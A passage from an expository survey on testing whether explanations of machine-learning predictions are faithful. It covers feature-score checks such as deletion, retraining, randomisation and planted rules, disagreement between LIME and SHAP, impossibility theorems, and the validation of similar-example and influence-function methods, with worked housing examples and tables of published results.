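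LEAFAGE's pair of displays meets several of these criteria. The bars and tables cover the same house and the same five features, and the tables add actual sizes and dates. The table of houses with the other label also works somewhat like a counterfactual, since it shows what "low" houses look like. But according to Xuan and colleagues, feature scores omit how features interact, and nearest neighbours omit the model's general patterns. Neither display fills the other's gap, so a reader of both still wouldn't learn that size adds more to the value of a well-finished house than to that of a shabby one, or whether living area matters as much elsewhere in the county.

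Xuan and colleagues have not tested their pairs on users. They plan to compare the pairs with an easier alternative, telling readers what an explanation leaves out.

When designers explain predictions with examples, they fairly often show feature importance too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 14 studies with example-based explanations, seven of which also showed feature importance. In one of those seven, users could see which parts of a cell had affected its classification and compare the cell with images from similar classes. Of the 58 studies that showed feature importance, 36 used no other kind of explanation.

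### When two explanations are too much

The combined LEAFAGE display shows ten similar houses with five features each, five feature-importance bars, and the record of the house itself, for a total of 60 values to explain a one-word prediction. Some participants liked the detail, others found it overwhelming, and some looked at only the examples or only the bars. This may be why adding the bars to the examples brought no measurable benefit.

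Other evidence on length is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction, but also a result in which the amount of information did not significantly affect task performance. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested explanations of recommendations made to groups, neither text nor text with a graph significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. Nobody has established how many examples people can use when the data is in tables. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) calls for experiments to find a limit, like the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind.

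LEAFAGE could use its feature importance scores to shorten its tables. The bars for bathrooms and bedrooms showed that neither mattered for the Ames house, and removing those two columns would cut the tables from 50 values to 30. But an owner whose record lists a bathroom that doesn't exist would no longer see the mistake.

Hiding the columns until someone asks for them avoids that problem. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this kind of layering after complaints of information overload. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image models, 12 participants said that filtering made explanations less overwhelming because they controlled how much they saw. But participants found controls that changed the explanation itself overwhelming. These opinions are about comfort and don't measure what people understood.

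Designers of a layered display must also decide what to show first, and Xuan and colleagues warn that the order of explanations affects how people interpret them. Starting with one similar "high" house beside one similar "low" house may be safer than starting with a bar chart. A bar chart is compact, but it produced the most wrong answers in the LEAFAGE study, and readers who stopped at the first display would see nothing else.

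## Checking whether feature scores are faithful to the model

The linear model inside LEAFAGE reproduced the house model's labels almost perfectly, but its feature-importance bars could still change order if someone recorded a house's age instead of its year of construction. Feature scores therefore need separate tests. Researchers have no true scores to compare them with, so they change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the scores are consistent with the results.

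### Deleting or keeping the top features

If living area has the highest score for a house, giving the house an average living area should change the prediction more than giving it an average number of bedrooms. Two common measures build on this idea. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the top features lowers the probability of the predicted label, and sufficiency is how much removing all the other features lowers it. Suppose the probability of the label "high" is 0.95 for the full record, 0.40 without the top feature and 0.90 with only the top feature. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

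*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied these measures to seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On 100 texts, deleting the words that KernelSHAP scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted answer by an average of 0.48 to 0.60, depending on the model. In a closer analysis of one model, LIME and KernelSHAP both did better than random rankings.

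Deleting one word at a time gives worse results. For a note about a patient with a sudden facial droop and slurred speech, the model gave "immediate care" a probability of 98.7%. Removing any single word changed this by less than one percentage point, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to support the prediction. A ranking based on single deletions therefore put "glasses" and "insistence" among the top five words.

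The scale of the measure can also favour one method. Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on probabilities and on log-odds. For six of the seven models, each version had slightly higher comprehensiveness when it was measured on the same scale the version used. The differences were not significant, but they suggest that the choice of scale can change which method ranks higher when their scores are close.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) ran a similar check in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so in different ways. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict California house prices and kept the 16 whose error was within 15% of the best. They did the same for wine quality and kept 27. They then shifted each feature by a fixed amount and compared the change in the prediction with the feature's score.

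| Check | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and changes in the prediction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature did not move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scoring features that still changed the prediction or the scores noticeably | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the top two scores were out of proportion to the features' effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

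Random scores would have a rank correlation of about zero, so the housing scores were a fair guide to which features the models responded to, while the wine scores were a poor one. Spieker and colleagues link the difference to the wine data's 11 correlated chemical features. Even for housing, when the bars were in the right order, their lengths were often misleading.

LIME's higher correlation doesn't show that it is more faithful than SHAP. The test shifts a feature to measure how steeply the prediction changes near the case, which is close to what a LIME coefficient estimates. A Shapley value measures a difference from a baseline, so the Shapley value for size can correctly be zero for a house of average size, but this test would count that zero as a mistake.

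Deletion results also depend on reading the formula correctly. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. The data had only 253 records. They replaced the top features with average values and defined fidelity as one minus the relative change in the prediction. Their text treats a high value as a sign that the features mattered, but the formula gives a high value when removing them changes little. Converting the results back into changes gives this table:

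| Model | Change without SHAP's top 3 | Change without LIME's top 3 | Change without 82 of the 83 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14.2% | 12.5% | About 24% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 38.0% | 37.8% | 38% |
| Neural network | 16.1% | 1.6% | About 27% |

For the neural network, removing SHAP's top three features had a clear effect, but removing LIME's top three had almost none. LIME still has the higher overall "Trust Score" in the audit, 0.81 versus 0.73 for SHAP, partly because small changes raise the score.

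The XGBoost fidelity was about 0.62 however many features Ralinirina and colleagues removed. They conclude that the model was too confident for the test to separate good explanations from bad ones. But both methods may have found the few features the model used, in which case removing 79 more would make no difference. Removing three random features would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but they report no such comparison.

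The audit also measured robustness, or how little the scores change when the input has slight noise added. SHAP was more robust than LIME on the random forest (0.90 against 0.70) and XGBoost (0.98 against 0.66), but less robust on the neural network (0.69 against 0.74). Robust scores can still be uninformative. For some confident XGBoost predictions, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, and scores that all stay at zero after the noise is added count as perfectly robust.

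### Retraining after deletion

Deleting features creates inputs that the model never saw in training. If a sentence is missing a third of its words, the prediction may change because the input is strange, not because the missing words mattered. The result also depends on how features are deleted. When Delaunay replaced words with a placeholder instead of removing them, comprehensiveness fell. Delaunay attributes this to the models' unfamiliarity with the placeholder.

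In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain. They delete the top-scoring features from all the training and test examples, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, any fall in accuracy should come from the lost information rather than from the gaps being unfamiliar. In their tests on images, many popular scoring methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

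However, the retrained model may work differently from the original. Suppose that every large house in the data also has a good quality score, every small house has a poor one, and the original model uses only size. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to size. If we delete size and retrain, the new model can use quality instead and be just as accurate. We would then wrongly conclude that size didn't matter to the original model. Retraining shows whether a feature carries information that the other features lack, which is a property of the data rather than of the original model.

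The result is also an average over many cases, so it cannot confirm the explanation of the prediction for one house. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use these explanation methods without access to the model, so they cannot retrain it.

Developers can instead prepare the original model for deletion tests, but only if they control its training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Steerling-8B by hiding some of the words in a text and having the model fill them in. Hidden words are therefore familiar input for the model, so a deletion test needs no second model.

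### Randomising the model

Feature scores that describe what a model has learned should change when its trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018) by randomizing the weights of image models layer by layer and recomputing the heatmaps. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same heatmaps afterwards. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any knowledge of the model. People could easily find them convincing, since most of us would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

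LEAFAGE multiplies each feature's weight by its value to get a score, so its scores could fail such a test if the software has not rescaled the features. Even if we draw the weights for construction year (1989) and living area (184) at random from the same normal distribution, the year will have the longer bar about 94% of the time.

A decision tree has no weights to randomise in this way, but Adebayo and colleagues' second test works for any model that can be retrained. It shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new model on them, and checks whether the scores change.

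Randomising a model's weights can expose a bad method but cannot show that a method is good, because scores that change completely with the weights may still rank the features wrongly. The comparison also needs a control, because LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples and their scores can change when nothing else does. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this noise by rerunning each method on unchanged inputs, then groups the age values in the data and checks how the score for age changes. KernelSHAP's score changed by more than its own noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking of features more than grouping the ages did.

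### Planting a known rule

Researchers can better test whether feature scores are faithful by giving the model a rule and checking whether the scores reveal it. In one example, Delaunay instructed the model to classify a medical note as "immediate" if it contained the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. The notes described minor complaints, so a model that answered "immediate" had almost certainly responded to the code word.

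The test makes sense only if the model follows the rule. One of the smaller models almost never did, and a faithful explanation of its answers would not have highlighted the code word. Delaunay therefore explained only cases where the model had followed the rule. This table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, pooled over six models:

| Planted rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP (both versions) |
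|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

All the methods found the code word when there was only one. When any one of several words was enough, deleting one barely changed the prediction because another was still there. LIME probably had trouble for a similar reason. It gives the most weight to copies close to the original, which usually keep at least one code word. Shapley values also count the combinations in which all the other code words are missing.

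But finding the right words is not the same as finding the rule. Suppose one house model outputs "high" for any house that is large or good, and another requires both. For a large, good house and a small, poor baseline, the results are:

| Rule for "high" | Remove size only | Remove quality only | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large or good | Still "high" | Still "high" | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Large and good | "Low" | "Low" | 0.5 and 0.5 |

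Two features can have the same Shapley values in a model that needs both of them as in a model that needs only one. An interaction score can distinguish these models because it is positive when both features are needed and negative when either is enough. Delaunay tested whether knowing the sign of the interaction helps four language models predict another model's answers in 55 new cases. Adding the signs to ordinary Shapley scores raised the accuracy of the largest of the four from 80% to 98%, but two of the others improved little or not at all.

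Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed sentences from film reviews and scored components inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, instead of words. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment, a changed component outscored an unchanged one about 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The scores therefore reflected added sentiment much better than removed sentiment.

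Planted rules are usually simpler than the rules a model learns from data, so a method that finds "saffron" may still fail on the wine data. The tests also assume an ordinary model, but a developer can deliberately build one that misleads methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### When two methods disagree

LIME and SHAP often rank features differently for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into some form of disagreement. Almost all of them thought the scores could not be compared across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of disagreement on these comparisons.

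Suppose one method's top four features for a house are living area (+), quality (+), year (+) and bathrooms (+). A second method's top four are living area (+), quality (−), bathrooms (+) and bedrooms (+).

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank | 2 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2 of 4 |
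| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same rank and sign | 1 of 4 |

The other two measures apply to any set of features the user cares about. One is the correlation between the two rankings, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in multiple cases, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, which have many more features. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

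Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to see how they chose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. They gave three main kinds of reasons: one method had better theory or was newer (33%), one explanation matched their intuition (32%), or LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and none of these reasons shows whether the scores fit the particular model. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only 14% suggested measuring fidelity.

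Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the earlier two-feature example, changing the baseline reversed the ranking of size and quality, although both calculations were exact. Sarpong and Commey argue that "Which one is correct?" is usually the wrong question to ask about two such explanations, since each follows from its own assumptions.

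Krishna and colleagues' results fit this view. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how steeply the prediction changes, and the second estimates how much a feature contributed. Krishna and colleagues took enough samples for the scores to settle, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

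To compare two contribution methods, a user can first give them the same baseline and output scale, then rerun each to see how much its scores vary by chance. On a linear model with a shared baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients are identical. If two methods still differ by more than chance on a black box, they may be treating interactions between features differently, or one may be approximating the model badly. The deletion test can help distinguish these causes.

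Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effect of changing each component. They also didn't predict the direction of the effect. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the methods explained a small classifier that read GPT-2's components, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2's own output. The result is still a reason for caution about *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users of such a model would see fewer conflicts, but they would still need to test whether the scores are faithful.

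Retraining a model can change its feature ranking even if the explanation method stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. When two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, which would make it unstable, so the features have to be ranked as tied to avoid the conflict. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

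They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Their theorem is about how important features are across a whole model. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know what generally drives house prices, but an owner contesting a valuation needs the scores of the one model that produced it.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A correctly calculated score can fail to show how the prediction would change if the house changed. Suppose a model values houses by living area alone, giving $150,000 to the baseline house of 120 square metres and $230,000 to the owner's house of 184. The score for living area is then $80,000. Above 184 square metres, the model could add $1,000 for each extra square metre, ignore the extra space, or even subtract money for it. The score is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the two predictions, so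 the owner cannot infer from it that an extension would raise the valuation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a property called efficiency in the section on Shapley values. If a model is a weighted sum of other models, a linear method's scores for it are the same weighted sum of their scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which models can behave differently near the case without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere.

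Under these conditions, suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. Add the chance of correctly answering "yes" when it would to the chance of correctly answering "no" when it would not. In the worst case, the total is no more than 1, and a coin toss also gets 1. The result covers three common uses of feature scores:

- describing how the model behaves near the case, for example by reading a positive score as "more of this feature would raise the prediction";
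- finding spurious features, for example by reading a score of zero as proof that the model ignores race;
- choosing what to change, for example by telling a rejected loan applicant to work on the feature with the most negative score.

Shapley values are both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues misstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist. Even given the theorem, the scores correctly divide up the difference in predicted value between the house and the baseline, and an owner who asks why this house is worth more than the baseline house gets a valid answer.

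The result also concerns the worst case, so it shows that scores can be useless for these purposes, not that they always are. In the housing test by Spieker and colleagues, SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the models' actual responses, which is far better than guessing. For the wine models, the correlation was only 0.29. The scores alone don't show users how closely they match a given model's responses.

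One response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with models so simple that there is little doubt about how to explain them, such as one that outputs 1 inside a region and 0 outside, and combines their scores to explain more complicated models. Without completeness, the theorem no longer applies, but this doesn't guarantee that the new scores will predict the model's behaviour. The plain gradient, which also lacks completeness, does answer the owner's question for very small changes.

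Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. An owner considering a 10-square-metre extension can change the floor area from 184 to 194 square metres and read the new predicted value. This takes one query, while KernelSHAP may take thousands and still not answer the question. Questions that involve many possible changes take more queries, and someone has to choose which changes to try.

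### Whether any explanation after the fact can be faithful

Rudin's objection applies to every method that explains a black box after training, and it is one of her reasons for preferring readable models. An explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and a person reading it may not know whether their case is one of those.

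The first part of this argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model, because a local explanation need not match the model everywhere. In a decision tree, for example, the tests that lead to a house's leaf explain its predicted value exactly, and they apply to every other house that reaches the same leaf. They don't describe the rest of the tree, but an owner asking about one house doesn't need them to. Shapley values can also be exact for one house and one baseline.

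This reply shows only that a local explanation can be faithful, but many are not. A LIME surrogate can fit the model badly even for houses similar to the one being explained, and readers seldom know how similar a house must be for the surrogate to hold. Rudin's practical point also still holds that if a readable model predicts as well as the black box, an owner can follow its reasoning without any of the tests in this section.

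Readable models, such as short lists of rules, are a realistic alternative for data like house prices and criminal records, but they cannot write essays. Madsen and colleagues try to apply the same principle to language models. Their model, Steerling-8B, passes its output through a layer of concepts that people can name, and the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from those concepts and a remainder. The loss in performance was small and did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, the exact sum covers only the step from concepts to scores, and the network that decides which concepts apply to a text is still a black box.

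## Checking whether the examples reflect what the model learned from

Similar examples and influential examples need different tests. The model should treat a similar example much as it treats the case being explained, while removing an influential example from the training data and retraining the model should change the prediction for that case.

### Testing similar examples

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum tests and applied them to 14 similarity measures on six datasets of images, text and tables.

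The first test adapts the randomisation test for feature scores. The ranking of training examples by similarity should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. Plain distance between inputs fails automatically because it never uses the model. Distance across the activations of all layers also failed, because the rankings before and after randomisation had a correlation above 0.7 on some datasets. Distance in the last layer passed, as did all the measures that use gradients. LEAFAGE's distance would fall between these passes and failures, because one of its two parts is plain distance.

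In the second test, the most similar training example must have the label that the model predicted. For the third test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two, so that cats and trucks might both be "A", and trained a network on the merged labels. The example most similar to a cat should then be another cat, not a truck. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out that with C original classes of equal size, a random choice passes either test one time in C, or 10% of the time with ten classes.

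| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance across all layers | Not on every dataset | 85% | 69% |
| Distance in the last layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

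The last two rows differ only in whether the length of a gradient counts. The cosine compares the directions in which two examples would push the model's parameters, while the dot product also multiplies by the lengths of their gradients. Suppose the case's gradient has length 1. A training example with a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of only 0.05 with the case gets a dot product of 5. It ranks above an example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, which gets a dot product of 0.9 despite pointing in almost the same direction as the case. Influence functions have the same weakness. Hanawa and colleagues found that these functions repeatedly selected the same few examples with very large gradients, whatever the class of the case.

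The cosine's near-perfect score in the same-class test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient of the loss already contains the label. In a simple two-label model whose features are never negative, examples with opposite labels push the parameters in opposing directions, so their cosine can never be positive. The 75% score in the subclass test is better evidence, because cats and trucks have the same label after merging.

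Hanawa and colleagues offer the two label tests as checks of plausibility, arguing that people will distrust explanations such as "this is a cat because that dog is similar". An influence score can be correct even if the example fails these tests. Koh and Liang's photographs of dogs helped a network to recognise a fish, and they would fail the same-class test even if their estimated influence was accurate.

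### Testing influential examples

The direct way to check an influence score is to remove the example and retrain the model enough times to average out random differences between runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that removed 50 training passages one at a time and repeated each removal with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Including the models trained on all the data, this took 2,550 training runs with a training set of only 1,024 passages.

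Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that removes many examples at once, which has a larger effect. Their linear datamodeling score works as follows:

1. Draw 100 to 500 random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the case being explained.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
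4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the real outputs, and average it over many cases.

Suppose four sales, A to D, have influence scores of 4, 2, 1 and −3 for an owner's "high" label, and we retrain on four of the possible pairs:

| Sales in the subset | Sum of scores | Retrained model's probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.88 |
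| A and D | 1 | 0.70 |

The scores put the second and third subsets in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8.

Park and colleagues found that training examples chosen by the similarity of a network's representations often look convincing, but that this similarity could not meaningfully predict the outputs of retrained models. This is the clearest evidence that the examples most similar to an input are not necessarily the ones that influenced the prediction.

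The score is also limited because it evaluates a method on all the training data, while a user sees perhaps five examples. A method can be wrong about most of the data and still identify the few examples that matter. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Treating the network as linear introduces a substantial error, but TRAK's scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can prevent the scores from doing this.

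### Noise in the retrained models

Random variation between runs affects this test too, so even a perfect method could not predict the retrained models' outputs exactly. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, λ was typically 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five, which is a common choice. For two language models, λ was only 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would score above 0.96 with five models per subset.

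A low published score may therefore reflect noisy retraining more than a bad method, and scores from different datasets are not comparable. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from repeated runs on the same subset and subtract it. Their correction reproduces the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many retrainings. Noise doesn't explain every low score, since it was modest for GPT-2 small, where an average of ten EK-FAC estimates still scored only 0.464.

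### Why influence estimates miss the effect of retraining

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found influence functions fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between influence estimates and retraining results to five sources. Two are approximation errors, from assuming the model's response is linear and from solving the equations approximately. These were usually at least ten times smaller than the other three, which arise because influence functions and retraining compute different quantities.

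One of the three is early stopping. Suppose the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6 stopped training at 2.5 instead of 3. If we delete the 6 and train until the prediction settles, it falls to 1.5, a change of −1. But with the 6 still in the data, the extra training would have raised the prediction to 3. The change of −1 therefore combines −1.5 from removing the 6 with +0.5 from training for longer. Bae and colleagues argue that in such cases the influence estimate can be more useful than the retrained model.

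Another source is curvature that has no inverse. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts their sum. Data with a mean of 3 fit a = 1 and b = 2 exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 3. The loss therefore has zero curvature along the line a + b = 3, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that there is then no unique answer to how the parameters would respond. A remedy called damping adds a constant to the curvature, which penalizes moving away from the current parameters. In the one-parameter mean model, whose curvature is 1, adding a constant of 1 would halve every estimated shift.

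The remaining source of difference is that the influence calculation starts from the trained model, while retraining from scratch starts from random parameters and may end at another point on the valley floor. In a real network, two such points can fit the training data equally well and still give different predictions for a new house.

### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae and colleagues define a quantity that influence functions do track, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

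mismatch with current predictions − ε × loss on the example + (λ/2) × (distance from current parameters)²

The first term averages over the training data, and for squared errors it is proportional to the squared difference between the new and old predictions. Setting ε to one over the number of training examples corresponds to removing the example. λ is the damping constant. The PBRF shows what happens when the model is made to do worse on one example while changing as little as possible elsewhere.

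Five networks were trained on handwritten digits, and influence estimates were calculated for 20 deletions from each network's training data. The table gives the rank correlation between these estimates and three other calculations of the change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
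| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, the correlations in the first column are indistinguishable from zero. The estimates therefore don't indicate what a network retrained from scratch would predict, but most of them match the PBRF well. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF is useful for finding mislabelled records, so a developer can use the estimates for that. They don't justify telling an owner that the label would have been different without a particular sale.

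*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that, in general, researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a way to base influence functions on more realistic assumptions, after reporting that their original form performs poorly in practice.

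### Different runs and groups of examples

An example's influence score changes from one training run to another. *f-INE* (2025) found large differences when only the random seed or the order of the data changed. A developer who deletes data because it seemed unimportant in one run may find that it matters in the next.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) respond by studying how training examples affect the spread of outputs over many training runs, rather than one model's output. An example can then matter because it makes the outputs more variable, even if their average stays the same. They also use this approach to derive influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. But the spread is more useful to someone about to train a model than to an owner, whose valuation came from one finished model.

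Most methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up individual scores, which introduces a separate error. With ten each of 1, 2 and 6 in the data, the influence function's estimate for removing one 6, a fall of 0.1 in the mean, was only 3% too small. Adding up ten such estimates gives a fall of 1 for removing all the 6s, but the mean falls by 1.5, from 3 to 1.5, so the estimate is a third too small, even in a model with no flat directions and no early stopping. In Bae and colleagues' experiments with a neural network, the error from the straight-line approximation also rose sharply as they removed more examples.

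### Checking methods that follow the training run

Methods based on unrolled training have a more modest target. Deng and colleagues check them by repeating a training run with the same data order but leaving one example out of one step. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model. The figure in brackets is for the older formula, which assumes plain gradient descent even though the models were trained with AdamW.

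| Model and data | Highest learning rate | Lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.21 (0.08) | 0.79 (0.72) |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.09 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.53) |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.73 (0.37) | 0.84 (0.48) |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.28 (0.16) | 0.67 (0.33) |

Matching the formula to the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. For the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, the new formula's correlation was six times the old one's but still too low to be of much use. Developers choose learning rates to train good models, so they may be unable to use the rates at which these attribution methods work best.

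Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error from the original run, without retraining. The estimates' rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, high enough for a developer to flag scores that are probably unreliable. These results all concern leaving an example out of a single step. Training usually passes over the data several times, so an example left out of one step may still affect the model in another.

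### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences that a language model learned something specific from. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each, they removed the matching sentences from the training data and trained a second model on what was left. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the second model got wrong, since the original model had probably learned those answers from the removed sentences.

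A good method should rank the removed sentences highly. The table shows what share of the top ten were removed sentences for the best influence method and for BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. The models were trained on about five billion tokens.

| What Sindlinger and colleagues removed | Share of the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | Worse |
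| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative ("not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, in a collection of openly licensed texts | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

These figures come from a contrastive ranking, which subtracts a training sentence's influence on a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the right one. BM25 probably did so well on reflexives because the two versions differ only in the reflexive pronoun. For facts, the same subtraction left BM25 matching little more than the answer's name, and BM25 improved substantially when it ranked by the right version alone. Influence functions needed the contrast to find reflexives and the words that need a negative. Ordinary users have only the model's output,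 so they should expect worse results for such patterns unless they supply a wrong version for comparison.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were more loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself", because both link a pronoun to the boy. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten under the K-FAC method mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these fragments on the remedy for outliers, scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

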